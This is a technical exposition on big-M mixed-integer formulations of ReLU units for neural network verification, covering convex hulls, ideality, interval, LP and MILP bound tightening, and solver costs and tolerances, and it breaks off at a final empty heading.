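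Suppose a verifier has to prove that this unit's output never exceeds 1. With the tight constants, the relaxation gives a maximum of 0.5, which completes the proof. With both constants set to 10, the maximum is 5.25, so the solver has to split the problem into the cases z = 0 and z = 1. In each case the model is exact, whatever the constants. Loose constants therefore weaken the relaxation only for units the solver hasn't branched on, but a large network has far too many units to branch on them all.

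Keeping the loose constants and adding h ≤ 0.5 and h̄ ≤ 1.5 as separate constraints helps, but doesn't recover the triangle. The new region is a parallelogram with corners (−1.5, 0), (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), and has twice the triangle's area. At g = −1 it allows an output of up to 0.5, while the triangle allows at most 0.125. The top side of the triangle comes from the trade-off between h and h̄ through z, so the tight values have to be the coefficients of z and 1 − z. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* points out that MILP solvers usually compute their own bounds during preprocessing, so some of this correction may happen automatically.

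The row with 1.5 and 1.5 uses the larger of the two maxima for both constants, which is a common shortcut. Several early verifiers did this, including the one by Cheng and colleagues. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect by making the same change to their own verifier, on a digit classifier with ε = 0.1. The mean time to solve the main problem rose from 0.08 seconds to 133 seconds per image, and the mean number of cases explored rose from about 2 to about 1,279. The larger triangle at each unit explains only part of this increase, because loose bounds in one layer also loosen the bounds the verifier computes for the next.

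### Ideal, but possibly for the wrong interval

The literature on ReLUs uses two standard terms from optimisation for a strong mixed-integer formulation, both defined in Vielma's *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques* (2012). A formulation of a set is sharp if its linear relaxation projects exactly onto the set's convex hull. It is ideal, or "locally ideal" in full, if every vertex of the relaxation has whole-number values for the integer variables. "Locally" means that the property applies to one part of a larger problem, such as a single unit in a network.

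Every ideal formulation is sharp. In an ideal formulation, the integer variables have whole-number values at every vertex of the relaxation, so each vertex is a solution of the mixed-integer model and its projection belongs to the original set. When the relaxation is bounded, each of its points is a weighted average of the vertices. The projection of each point is therefore a weighted average of the projected vertices, so it lies in the convex hull.

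A sharp formulation may not be ideal. Vielma gives an example with a function made of three straight pieces and one 0-1 variable per piece. Minimising the function over the relaxation can return an optimal point on the graph with two of the 0-1 variables at one half. The value is correct because the formulation is sharp, but the fractional variables make the solver branch unnecessarily. An ideal formulation avoids this when the solver returns a vertex, because the 0-1 variables are whole numbers at every vertex.

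The ReLU model turns out to be ideal, and a picture in three dimensions shows why. Since g = h − h̄, the remaining variables h, h̄ and z determine everything. They satisfy four inequalities, h ≥ 0, h̄ ≥ 0, h ≤ H′z and h̄ ≤ H̄′(1 − z), which together imply 0 ≤ z ≤ 1. For any positive constants these inequalities form a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. Three faces meet at each vertex, so replacing three of the inequalities with equations gives the vertices one by one:

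| Vertex (h, h̄, z) | Projection onto (g, h) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, H̄′, 0) | (−H̄′, 0) |
| (H′, 0, 1) | (H′, H′) |

All four vertices have z equal to 0 or 1, so the formulation is ideal. The tetrahedron has one edge at z = 0, where the unit is inactive, and one at z = 1, where it is active. Its slice at a given z is a rectangle with sides H′z and H̄′(1 − z). The projection maps the four vertices to the three corners of the triangle, because the two vertices with g = 0, one at z = 0 and one at z = 1, both land on (0, 0).

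This argument does not require H′ and H̄′ to be tight. The model with constants 10 and 10 is also ideal, but for a unit whose g ranges from −10 to 10. That interval is the true range of g exactly when the constants are tight.

This distinction explains why the literature can seem inconsistent. Anderson and colleagues state that the big-M model is ideal for a ReLU of one variable on an interval containing zero, and they take the interval as given. Huchette and colleagues call the model locally ideal when the unit has a single input, but add in the same passage that its strength depends heavily on the constants. Both statements are correct. Gokavarapu's theorem is labelled "ideality", but it establishes sharpness, which means that the relaxation projects onto the hull.

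The loose model is no longer ideal once the true range of g is imposed on it. For g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 with constants 10 and 10, adding g ≤ 0.5 cuts the tetrahedron and creates new vertices. One of them has h = 5.25, h̄ = 4.75 and z = 0.525, an output that the unit can't produce. Another has h = 0.5, h̄ = 0 and z = 0.05, where the output is correct but z is still a fraction. With the tight constants, g ≤ 0.5 removes nothing, and an output of 0.5 forces z to be 1.

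*Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) describes the model as giving the convex hull over a single combined variable, the weighted sum of the inputs. Tjeng and colleagues call their formulation sharp under the same condition, that nothing is known about g except its bounds.

The lemma needs a proof because tight constants don't produce the convex hull in every big-M model. Vielma describes a union of two roof-shaped solids, each one unit high, with one turned at a right angle to the other. No point of their convex hull is higher than 1, but the relaxation of the big-M model with the smallest valid constants reaches a height of 1.5. Vielma also cites a theorem by Blair that, for a closely related family of formulations, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given formulation is sharp. A single ReLU is an unusually favorable case because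 its two pieces are line segments that share an endpoint.

### Zero and negative constants

The lemma allows H or H̄ to be zero, but the elimination divides by both, so these cases need a separate check. If H = 0, then h ≤ Hz becomes h ≤ 0, and the output is zero. The complement h̄ ranges from 0 to H̄, so g = −h̄ ranges from −H̄ to 0. The projection is the segment from (−H̄, 0) to (0, 0), which is the graph of the unit over that range and therefore its own convex hull. If H̄ = 0, the complement is zero, and the projection is the segment h = g from (0, 0) to (H, H), which is again the correct hull. If both are zero, only the point (0, 0) remains. The lemma holds in all three cases.

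The lemma excludes the case where the maximum is negative. Changing the bias of the last example to −2.5 gives g = x₁ + x₂ − 2.5, which ranges from −2.5 to −0.5. The unit is stably inactive, and the hull of its graph is the segment from (−2.5, 0) to (−0.5, 0). If H is the true maximum, −0.5, the constraints h ≤ −0.5z and h ≥ 0 force both h and z to be zero, which is correct. But the remaining constraints only require h̄ to be between 0 and 2.5, so g can be anything from −2.5 to 0, and the projection extends 0.5 beyond the true range.

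Setting H to zero gives the same segment. Requiring z to be 0 or 1 doesn't help either, because the constraints cannot enforce h̄ ≥ 0.5. The always-active case is symmetric. For g = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, the constraints allow g to fall to 0.

In a complete model this excess is usually harmless. The equation that computes g from the inputs keeps g at or below −0.5 as long as the inputs stay in their allowed set, and the output is correct in any case. Gokavarapu avoids the problem by keeping the limits on g as an explicit constraint, so that theorem also covers stable units.

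A more serious problem arises if a verifier's bounds don't show that a unit is stable. This can happen in deeper layers, where bounds are often loose. Suppose the verifier has only established that g = x₁ + x₂ − 2.5 lies between −2.5 and 0.5. It then uses H′ = 0.5 and H̄′ = 2.5 and gives the unit a full triangle. At g = −0.5 the relaxation allows an output of 1/3, although the unit always outputs 0.

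### Replacing stable units

Once a verifier has proved that a unit is stable, it doesn't need the constants, the complement or the 0-1 variable. The equation h = 0 replaces the whole model if the unit is always inactive, and h = g replaces it if the unit is always active. The bounds don't have to be tight to prove stability, since any valid upper bound on g that is at most zero shows that the unit is inactive. *DCEmbed* (2026), which uses the big-M model as a baseline, makes these replacements whenever the upper bound is at most zero or the lower bound is at least zero.

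Serra and Ramalingam use a stricter test for active units, requiring the smallest value of g to be above zero. The difference matters only when that smallest value is exactly zero. A verifier can still safely replace the model of such a unit with h = g, because this gives the right output. But the unit is inactive when g = 0, and a method that counts patterns of active units has to track that.

The same replacement can remove stable units from the network itself. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes 2h − x₁, where h is the output of the always-active unit g = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5. Substituting g for h gives x₁ + 2x₂ + 1, so the next unit can work directly from the inputs. If h came from an always-inactive unit instead, it would be 0 and the term 2h would disappear. Huchette and colleagues describe both changes, and note that a skip connection, a link that bypasses a layer, can also carry an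 active unit's value forward.

One of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 4,804 ReLUs. With ε = 0.1, they proved that on average about 3,130 were inactive and 1,553 active over the whole box around a test image. Only the remaining 121 or so needed a 0-1 variable, and the tightness of H and H̄ still mattered for these. A second classifier with the same layout, trained by a different method, had about 546 such units.

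## What does the arg max mean, and over which inputs is it taken?

The constants H and H̄ in Serra and Ramalingam's lemma are the largest values of g and −g. Serra and Ramalingam write them with "arg max", which normally denotes the input at which a maximum occurs. When the allowed inputs form a box, the constants for a first-layer unit are easy to compute. In later layers, the computed values depend on how accurately the calculation models the earlier layers. Three standard methods can give three different upper bounds for the same unit, and only an exact model of the earlier layers always gives the true maximum.

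### A value and the input that reaches it

The maximum of a function is its largest value, and the arg max is the input, or set of inputs, where the function takes that value. For g = 3x₁ − 2x₂ with inputs between 0 and 1, the maximum is 3 and the arg max is the point (1, 0). The constant H has to be the maximum, 3, because it caps the output in the constraint h ≤ Hz and so must be a single number rather than a pair of inputs.

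Confusing the maximum with the arg max would be harder to notice with a single input, because both are then numbers. For example, if g = 5x − 2 with x between 0 and 1, the maximum is 3 and the arg max is 1. Using 1 as the constant would be invalid, because g exceeds 1 for every x above 0.6.

The rest of the paper makes clear that Serra and Ramalingam mean the value. Just after the lemma they describe H and H̄ as the smallest possible constants, and their formula for computing H uses a plain maximum. Anderson and colleagues write the same quantity as

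M⁺(f; D) = max f(x) over all x in D

where f is the weighted sum plus bias and D is the set of allowed inputs to the unit. They write M⁻ for the minimum, so H = M⁺ and H̄ = −M⁻.

This notation also includes the set D, which the lemma leaves out. The lemma's arg max ranges over the previous layer's pre-activation values in the main text and over that layer's outputs in the appendix. The two versions agree if both range over values the network can produce, because the pre-activation values determine the outputs. But the lemma doesn't specify which values are allowed, and that choice affects the answer for a unit in a later layer.

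### What the maximising input proves

H = 3 is the tightest bound for g = 3x₁ − 2x₂. Since 3x₁ is at most 3 and −2x₂ is at most 0, g never exceeds 3. The input (1, 0) gives g = 3, so no smaller constant is valid. Anyone can check this value by running the network on that input.

Other inputs give only lower bounds on H. For example, g = 2.5 at the input (0.9, 0.1), so H must be at least 2.5, but 2.5 is not itself a valid constant. The maximum of a relaxation is an upper bound, since it is never below the true maximum. If an input and a relaxation give the same number, that number is the true maximum.

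A MILP solver tracks the value of the best solution it has found and a proven limit on the value of any solution, and it finishes when the two are equal. If it runs out of time, the verifier can still use the proven limit as a constant, but not the value of the best solution. Tjeng and colleagues make this point in response to Cheng and colleagues, who had asserted that stopping early gives no useful bound. Badilla and colleagues use the proven limit in the same way when their solver doesn't reach an optimal solution.

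The arg max can contain many inputs, and any one of them is enough for the proof. It contains at least one whenever the allowed inputs form a box that includes its edges, because g is continuous. If the box excluded the edge x₁ = 1, g would come arbitrarily close to 3 without reaching it. The arg max would then be empty, although 3 would still be the smallest valid constant.

### Why intervals are exact in the first layer

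To find the largest value of g, interval arithmetic maximizes each term in the weighted sum separately and adds the results. It uses the upper end of an input's range if the weight is positive and the lower end if the weight is negative. To find the smallest value of g, it does the opposite.

On a box, interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum for a first-layer unit. Each input can take either end of its range independently of the others, so a single corner of the box maximises all the terms at once and belongs to the arg max. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use only interval arithmetic for the first layer, since no slower method could improve on it.

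The result can fail if the allowed inputs don't form a box. Suppose g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where both inputs are between 0 and 1 and must also satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic ignores the extra condition and gives a maximum of 0.5, but the true maximum is −0.5, so the unit is always inactive. A linear program that includes the condition finds the true maximum, because no ReLU comes before the first layer, so there is nothing to relax.

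The bounds also depend on the size of the box. If a verifier only has to check inputs within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.2), g = 3x₁ − 2x₂ ranges from 1.5 to 2.5, instead of from −2 to 3 over the full box. Bounds computed over the full box remain valid for every smaller box inside it, so a verifier can reuse them for many images, but they are usually looser.

### Three sets for a later layer

For a unit in a later layer, g is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. These outputs all depend on the same network inputs, so they may not be able to reach their largest values together. The three standard bounds differ in how much of this dependence they keep:

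- **Interval bounds** let each output of the previous layer take any value in its own range, independently of the others. The search set is a box.
- **LP bounds** keep the network's inputs and all the earlier layers, but let each 0-1 variable take fractional values. Every earlier unstable unit can then produce any point in its triangle.
- **MILP bounds** keep the inputs, the earlier layers and the 0-1 requirement. The search set contains only what the network can compute.

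If all three methods use the same ranges for the earlier units, the box contains every combination of outputs that the linear relaxation allows, and the relaxation contains every combination that the network can produce. The upper bound on g therefore never rises as we move from intervals to LP to MILP.

The names of the three methods vary between papers. Tjeng and colleagues call them IA, LP and FULL. Badilla and colleagues call LP bounds "weak" and MILP bounds "strong", and compare them with "naive" bounds, which are looser than ordinary interval bounds because they ignore the signs of the weights.

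### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its first layer has two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

A unit in the second layer has the pre-activation value g = h₁ + h₂ − 1. Both first-layer pre-activation values range from −2 to 2, so h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 2.

**Intervals.** Setting both outputs to 2 gives g = 3. For the network to produce these outputs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would both have to equal 2, which requires x₁ = 2, a value outside the box.

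**Linear program.** All the big-M constants in the first layer are 2, so the top sides of the two triangles are

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1,  h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

Adding them cancels x₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. Since x₁ is at most 1, the sum is at most 3 and g is at most 2. The relaxation reaches g = 2 at the input (1, 0), with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 and both 0-1 variables at 0.75. The real network gives h₁ = h₂ = 1 at that input.

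In the exact model, if both first-layer units are active, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If neither is active, the sum is 0. So g is at most 1. It equals 1 at (1, 0) and at every other input with x₁ = 1, so the arg max is a whole edge of the input box.

The lower bound is −1 with all three methods. The outputs h₁ and h₂ can't be negative, and the input (−1, 0) makes them both zero. H̄ is therefore 1 each time, and only H changes:

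| Bound | Point where g is largest | H | Area of triangle | Cap on output at g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | h₁ = h₂ = 2, which no input produces | 3 | 1.5 | 3/4 |
| LP | (1, 0), with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| MILP | (1, 0), with h₁ = h₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 |

At g = 0, the real unit outputs 0, but the MILP triangle, which is the tightest, allows outputs up to 1/2, and the interval triangle allows up to 3/4. At g = 1, the true maximum of g, the unit outputs 1. The MILP triangle allows only that value, while the LP triangle allows up to 4/3 and the interval triangle up to 3/2.

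Plotting h₁ against h₂ shows where the differences come from. The interval method searches a square with side 2 and area 4. The linear relaxation cuts off the corner beyond the line h₁ + h₂ = 3, leaving an area of 3.5. The real network produces only the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose area is 2. The three sets differ near the corner (2, 2), where g is largest, but they all contain (0, 0), where g is smallest.

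Whether this difference matters depends on the weights of the second-layer unit. If the unit computed h₁ − h₂ instead, its maximum would be at (2, 0) and its minimum at (0, 2). The network can produce both points, so all three methods would give the exact range, from −2 to 2.

The naive method of Badilla and colleagues does worse than any of the three in this example. It multiplies the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights by the largest bound in the previous layer, then adds the absolute value of the bias. This gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 for both H and H̄, and a triangle with an area of 12.5.

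A smaller constant also restricts the values the relaxed earlier layers can take. Suppose the network's final output is h = max(0, g), and a verifier solves a linear program for the largest output. The answer is 2.25 with the interval constants for the last unit, 2 with the LP constants, and 1, the true maximum, with the MILP constants. The MILP constants force g ≤ 1, which rules out the false combination h₁ = h₂ = 1.5.

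### Working through the layers

A verifier needs constants for the earlier units before it can model a later one, so it starts at the inputs and works forwards:

1. Compute the first layer's bounds, using interval arithmetic if the allowed inputs form a box.
2. For a unit in the next layer, build a model of the earlier layers with the constants already found.
3. Maximise g over this model to get H, then minimise g and reverse the sign to get H̄.
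4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the rest of the layer, add its units to the model, and move on to the next layer.

This means solving two optimisation problems per unit. Serra and Ramalingam describe the MILP version, and *Fastened CROWN* (2019) describes the LP version. A verifier can sometimes skip one of them. For example, if the maximum of g is at most zero, the unit is always inactive, so the verifier doesn't need the minimum of g.

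The model only has to include units that can affect the one being bounded, so it can leave out later layers and other units in the same layer. Because units in the same layer don't affect each other, Badilla and colleagues solve the problems for a whole layer in parallel. Salman and colleagues warn that a practical network can have millions of units, and therefore millions of problems to solve.

The accuracy of the earlier constants affects LP bounds but not fully solved MILP bounds. In the worked example, 10 is also a valid value for all four first-layer constants. With this value, the exact model still gives a maximum of 1, since any valid constants keep it exact. But the linear relaxation now allows h₁ = h₂ = 5.5 at the input (1, 0), so its upper bound on g rises from 2 to 10. That is worse than the interval bound of 3 computed from the true ranges of h₁ and h₂. An LP method therefore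 depends on good bounds at every earlier layer.

A verifier can also keep the 0-1 requirement for some earlier units and relax it for others. Tjeng and colleagues note that this still gives valid bounds. They aren't always tighter than the bounds from relaxing every unit. In the example, modelling h₁ exactly and relaxing only h₂ still allows g = 2. At the input (1, 1), h₁ is correctly 2, but the triangle for h₂ allows it to be 1 when it should be 0.

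### Which set satisfies the lemma

For a unit inside the real network, the lemma's two maxima must be taken over the earlier outputs that the network can produce from its allowed inputs. Solving the MILPs to optimality gives the maxima over exactly this set. In the example, these are H = H̄ = 1, and the relaxation of the unit is the convex hull of its graph over [−1, 1].

With the weaker bounds, the lemma gives the hull over a wider interval, [−1, 2] for the LP constants and [−1, 3] for the interval constants. If h₁ and h₂ were independent inputs, each ranging from 0 to 2, g could reach 3 and the interval constants would be the tightest.

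A faster method can still happen to find the true maximum, and a verifier can sometimes confirm this with almost no extra work by running the real network on the input from the LP solution. In the example, the LP minimum of −1 occurs at (−1, 0), among other inputs, and the network also gives g = −1 there, so H̄ = 1 is tight. The LP maximum of 2 occurs at (1, 0), where the network gives only 1, so the true maximum is between 1 and 2. This test can't prove that the LP bound of 2 is loose, because a different input might reach it.

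### Limits on the network's output

The allowed set of inputs can also depend on limits on the network's output. Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, study networks that stand in for complicated processes, such as the flow of oil and gas through pipes, inside larger planning problems. If such a problem limits the network's output, only inputs whose outputs satisfy the limit matter, and this can shrink the range of a unit even in an early layer.

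In the worked example, suppose the final output h = max(0, g) must be at least 0.5. Then g must be at least 0.5, and h₁ + h₂ must be at least 1.5. This raises the lowest possible value of the first unit's pre-activation, x₁ + x₂, from −2 to −0.5. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, then h₁ = 0, so h₂ must be at least 1.5. That requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.5, and the lowest value of x₁ + x₂ that satisfies it is −0.5, at (0.5, −1). The first unit's H̄ and the area of its triangle both fall from 2 to 0.5.

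A linear relaxation of the whole network does not give this improvement. At the input (−1, −1), the relaxation allows h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, which makes g = 0. The last unit's triangle then allows an output of 0.5, even with the tightest constants. The relaxed network meets the output limit with x₁ + x₂ still at −2, so the bound doesn't change.

Grimstad and Andersson found a similar pattern in ten randomly generated networks, each with three inputs, three hidden layers and one output. They narrowed the allowed output in steps from [−1, 1] to the single value 0 and compared five ways of computing bounds. Three of these could in principle pass information backwards from the output. Only the one that used an exact model of every layer tightened the bounds significantly.

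They add that repeating a procedure that includes later layers can tighten its bounds further. The first run computes bounds for the later units, and the second run uses them as extra constraints on the earlier units.

Constants tightened in this way are valid only while the output limit applies. In the example, H̄ = 0.5 for the first unit excludes the input (−1, −1). This is correct when the output must be at least 0.5, because the network outputs 0 at that input. Without the limit, (−1, −1) is allowed, and the same constant would wrongly exclude it.

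## What do the tightest bounds cost, and when do they pay?

The tightest bounds are NP-hard to compute, and a verifier may need two for every unit. LP bounds take much less time and are often close, so they are usually the better choice for a single question about a network of moderate depth. The tightest bounds are most useful in deep networks, where LP bounds loosen from layer to layer, and in problems solved many times with the same constants.

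### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

A unit's H is below 3 exactly when no allowed input makes g reach 3. Checking this is a verification problem for the layers below the unit, with g in place of the network's output. Badilla and colleagues note that computing the tightest bounds is NP-hard, and credit the result to the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier.

The difficulty begins as early as the second layer. One way to see this is to turn 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, into a question about H. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Give a network one input x per variable, between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its first layer supplies two kinds of quantity:

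- For each condition, let s be the sum of x for every plain variable and 1 − x for every negated one. The shortfall max(0, 1 − s) is then 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails, as long as the inputs are whole numbers.
- For each variable, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. It is zero only when the input is a definite true or false.

A unit in the second layer computes g by subtracting all the shortfalls and distances from the number of conditions. The shortfalls and distances are never negative, so g is at most the number of conditions, and it equals that number only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. A fast method for computing H could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

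A smaller example with two variables and the four conditions "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" shows how the faster bounds fail. Every choice of true and false breaks exactly one condition, and the true maximum of g is 3. Interval arithmetic gives 6. The linear relaxation gives 4, which it reaches at x = y = 1/2 because the triangles let both distances be zero there. The answer is also 4 for any list of four conditions that can all hold, so the LP bound can't be used to tell whether all four conditions in a list can hold.

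The difficulty also grows with depth, because the model for a unit contains 0-1 variables for the unstable units in all earlier layers. In the last hidden layer, each bound can be nearly as hard to compute as the answer to the original question.

### Stopping the solver early

A solver that stops early still gives a valid constant, called the dual bound. The solver splits the problem into cases and computes the maximum of the linear relaxation in each case it hasn't settled. The dual bound is the largest of these maxima. The true maximum lies in one of the cases, so it can't exceed the dual bound, which never rises as the search continues.

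In the example with four conditions, the dual bound starts at the LP bound of 4. Suppose the solver splits on the unit max(0, 2x − 1), so x is at most 1/2 in one case and at least 1/2 in the other. The distance for x is now exact, and the relaxation's maximum is 3.5 in both cases. Splitting each case again on the matching unit for y lowers all four maxima to 3. A solver that stopped after the first split would return 3.5, a valid bound that is tighter than the LP bound but still above the true maximum.

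Stopping early can save a lot of time while loosening the bounds very little. Grimstad and Andersson tightened the bounds of deep networks that model the flow in an oil pipeline. With no time limit, this took an average of 5,080 seconds per network. A limit of 60 seconds per problem cut the average to 1,771 seconds, and the resulting bounds differed from the exact ones by about 0.1%.

### How tight constants save time

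Tighter constants leave fewer unstable units, each with a smaller triangle, so the solver can discard more cases without splitting them further.

The saving has to be weighed against the time spent computing the bounds. On a digit classifier with ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier spent an average of 3.44 seconds per image on bounds and 0.08 seconds on the main problem. For at least half of the images, the bounds were tight enough that the solver explored no cases.

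A method called progressive tightening kept down the time spent on bounds. It starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for units that the intervals leave unstable. Using linear programs from the start raised that time to 7.66 seconds and left the average number of cases unchanged.

They also tried computing one set of bounds for all possible images and reusing it. This took 3,593 seconds once, and 1.49 seconds per image after that. But these bounds were looser, so the mean time for the main problem rose to 56 seconds, and the mean number of cases rose from about 2 to about 650. Not counting the initial hour, each image took about sixteen times as long as before.

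A solver can also tighten bounds during the search, since every split narrows the set of remaining inputs. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for graph neural networks, which take a set of linked points as input. An attacker may add or remove only a few links, so each change the solver settles on leaves fewer available. The paper's rules use this budget to narrow the ranges without solving extra optimisation problems. In a toy example, the budget narrows a range from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9] before the solver makes any decisions. Using the rules both before and during the search let an open-source solver settle 266 more test problems.

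### How close LP bounds come to exact ones

Badilla and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of bounds. They trained 96 networks to read handwritten digits, using four layouts, including one with 2 hidden layers of 800 units and one with 10 layers of 100. For each layout they varied the penalty on large weights during training (two types at three strengths) and the threshold below which they deleted weights afterwards (four values).

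For every unit, they computed MILP bounds, LP bounds and the much looser naive bounds. They used the commercial solver Gurobi for the MILP and LP bounds, allowing up to an hour per bound. Some MILP bounds may not be exact, because the solver could run out of time.

The LP bounds were close to the MILP bounds even in the last layer, where the difference should be largest. The worst case was a ten-layer network where the LP bound was twice the MILP bound. The relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer, which explains why a method that is nearly exact in a shallow network can give loose bounds in a deep one.

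LP bounds were also faster to compute, and their running time was more predictable. Using stronger penalties and deleting more weights sped up the MILP bounds much more than the LP bounds. The time needed to compute exact bounds therefore depends on how the network was trained, as well as on its size.

Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in a verification problem, searching for a small change to an image that alters its classification. They took one network of each layout and ten images, one of each digit, and let each pixel change by up to 0.18. Each run had a one-hour limit. They counted how many problems the solver finished, and in how many the best solution found and the dual bound were less than 1% apart.

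MILP bounds led to the most finished problems, followed by LP bounds and then naive bounds. On the 1% measure, LP bounds did better overall. The results also varied with the layout:

- In the shallower networks, all three kinds of bounds reached the 1% mark, and even the naive bounds worked well.
- In the network with two layers of 800 units, LP bounds did better than MILP bounds.
- In the deepest networks, MILP bounds gave the best results.

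These comparisons leave out the time spent computing the bounds, which favours the MILP bounds. They also use ten images per layout, so a small difference could be due to chance. The result for the 800-unit layers is possible because the constants influence which cases a solver tries first, and a tighter model can lead it to try them in an order that takes longer.

Badilla and colleagues suggest using naive bounds in the first layers, LP bounds in the middle and MILP bounds in the deepest layers. When the inputs form a box, ordinary interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer, so it is a better choice there.

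### Larger networks and harder problems

Grimstad and Andersson had earlier timed both the computation of bounds and the solving that followed. They trained networks to imitate random quadratic functions, then used a solver to minimise one network's output while holding another's at a fixed value. The table gives the average total time for five problems of each size, with a limit of 600 seconds. The MILP bounds had a limit of one second per problem.

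| Inputs | Units in hidden layers | Interval | LP | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40, 20 | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 4.0 s |
| 4 | 50, 20 | 3.6 s | 2.1 s | 8.9 s |
| 5 | 50, 30, 30 | 204 s (4 of 5 solved) | 140 s (4 of 5 solved) | 109 s |
| 6 | 80, 40, 40 | 433 s (2 of 5 solved) | 301 s (3 of 5 solved) | 274 s |

As the problems grow, the fastest method changes from intervals to LP to MILP. With six inputs, the MILP method spends 196 of its 274 seconds on bounds, but it is the only method that solves all five problems. The average times for the other two understate how long they would need, because the time limit cut off the runs that failed.

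By contrast, *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* states that the effort of computing MILP bounds soon outweighs the savings, so it tests only LP bounds. The tests use 1,080 networks that imitate three wavy two-dimensional surfaces. The networks have one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 units, and the task is to find the minimum of each network's output within 300 seconds.

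LP bounds cut the average width of the ranges to 54% of the width under interval arithmetic and raised the share of stable units by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that the solver finished with both kinds of bounds, LP bounds cut the solving time to 57% of the time with interval arithmetic. But they raised the number of finished problems only from 911 to 912.

The disagreement over MILP bounds is mostly about which problems matter. Spending minutes on tighter bounds is a waste when a solver finishes in seconds with LP bounds. But with LP bounds the solver doesn't finish two of the five largest problems in the table, so solve times can't be compared for those two.

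### Changing the network

Training choices can matter more than the method for computing bounds. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* also compared networks trained with and without a penalty on the size of the weights. Without the penalty, the solver finished 151 of 360 problems. With a moderate penalty, it finished 352, and it took about a tenth of the time on the problems it solved in both cases. In contrast, switching off a random 10% of the units during training, a method called dropout, made the ranges about 13 times as wide and the solving time almost six times as long.

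The same study tried to shrink the constants of a trained network without changing its function. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing the outgoing weights by c cancels the effect. Choosing a good c for every unit cut the average width of the interval ranges to 39% of its original value, a larger reduction than LP bounds achieved, but solving time fell only to 94% of the original.

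The benefit was so small because scaling a unit does not tighten its relaxation. Scaling by c multiplies g, h, H and H̄ by the same factor, so the triangle keeps its shape, and the next layer's weights undo the change in size. The relaxation therefore allows exactly the same network outputs as before. A constant is loose when it is larger than the maximum of g, and scaling both by c leaves their ratio unchanged.

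Deleting weights changes the relaxation. In interval arithmetic, the width of a unit's range is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Setting a weight to zero removes a term from the sum, and a ReLU never widens a range, so no later range can grow. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* proves this for any set of deleted weights, provided the others stay fixed. Retraining afterwards could widen the ranges, but in the paper's experiments they still narrowed.

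Those experiments covered 780 networks that approximate a wavy surface and 260 that approximate a chemical plant, with a two-hour limit per problem. The largest deep network had 20 layers of 102 units, and its interval ranges reached an average width of about 10¹⁰. Growth by a factor of about three per layer would be enough to reach that width. One pruning method, which removed 60% of the units, narrowed the ranges by up to ten orders of magnitude.

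Pruning made the optimisation ten to ten thousand times as fast, depending on the size of the original network. Tighter bounds don't account for all of this speedup, because pruning also removes 0-1 variables and makes each linear program smaller. The study doesn't measure how much each of these three changes contributes.

Pruning produces a different network, which may be less accurate. In the smallest deep networks, deleting 99% of the weights raised the average error by as much as 70 percentage points, although larger networks lost much less accuracy. A robustness proof for the pruned network also doesn't apply to the original. Pruning therefore suits an engineer who can still choose which network to use, while LP and MILP bounds also work for a network already in service.

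### When a unit that is off still has an output

Very large constants can make a solver return a wrong answer as well as slow it down. Solvers do their arithmetic with rounded numbers, so they accept a value of z that is only close to 0 or 1. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives a default tolerance of 10⁻⁵ for variables like z.

Suppose a verifier skips tightening and sets H = H̄ = 100,000. The solver may accept z = 0.00001 as zero, the value for a unit that is off. But the constraint h ≤ Hz then allows the unit to output up to 1. At g = −0.5, for example, h = 1 and h̄ = 1.5 satisfy every constraint, although the true output is 0. With H = 3, the same error in z allows an output of at most 0.00003.

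Gurobi's *Dealing with big-M constraints* calls these constraints "a regular source of instability" and warns about the same effect, using a constant of a million as its example. With a constant of 10¹⁰, which is the width of the ranges in the unpruned 20-layer networks, a unit that counts as off could output 100,000.

This error adds false points to the model without removing true ones. A verifier might therefore report an adversarial example that doesn't exist, but running the network on that input would expose the mistake. Rounding errors elsewhere can be more dangerous. If a solver reports a maximum for g that is slightly too low, the constant H is invalid, and the model may exclude a real adversarial example. Gurobi acknowledges that it can't mathematically prove that its solution to a mixed-integer problem is optimal.

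### Checking an LP bound in exact arithmetic

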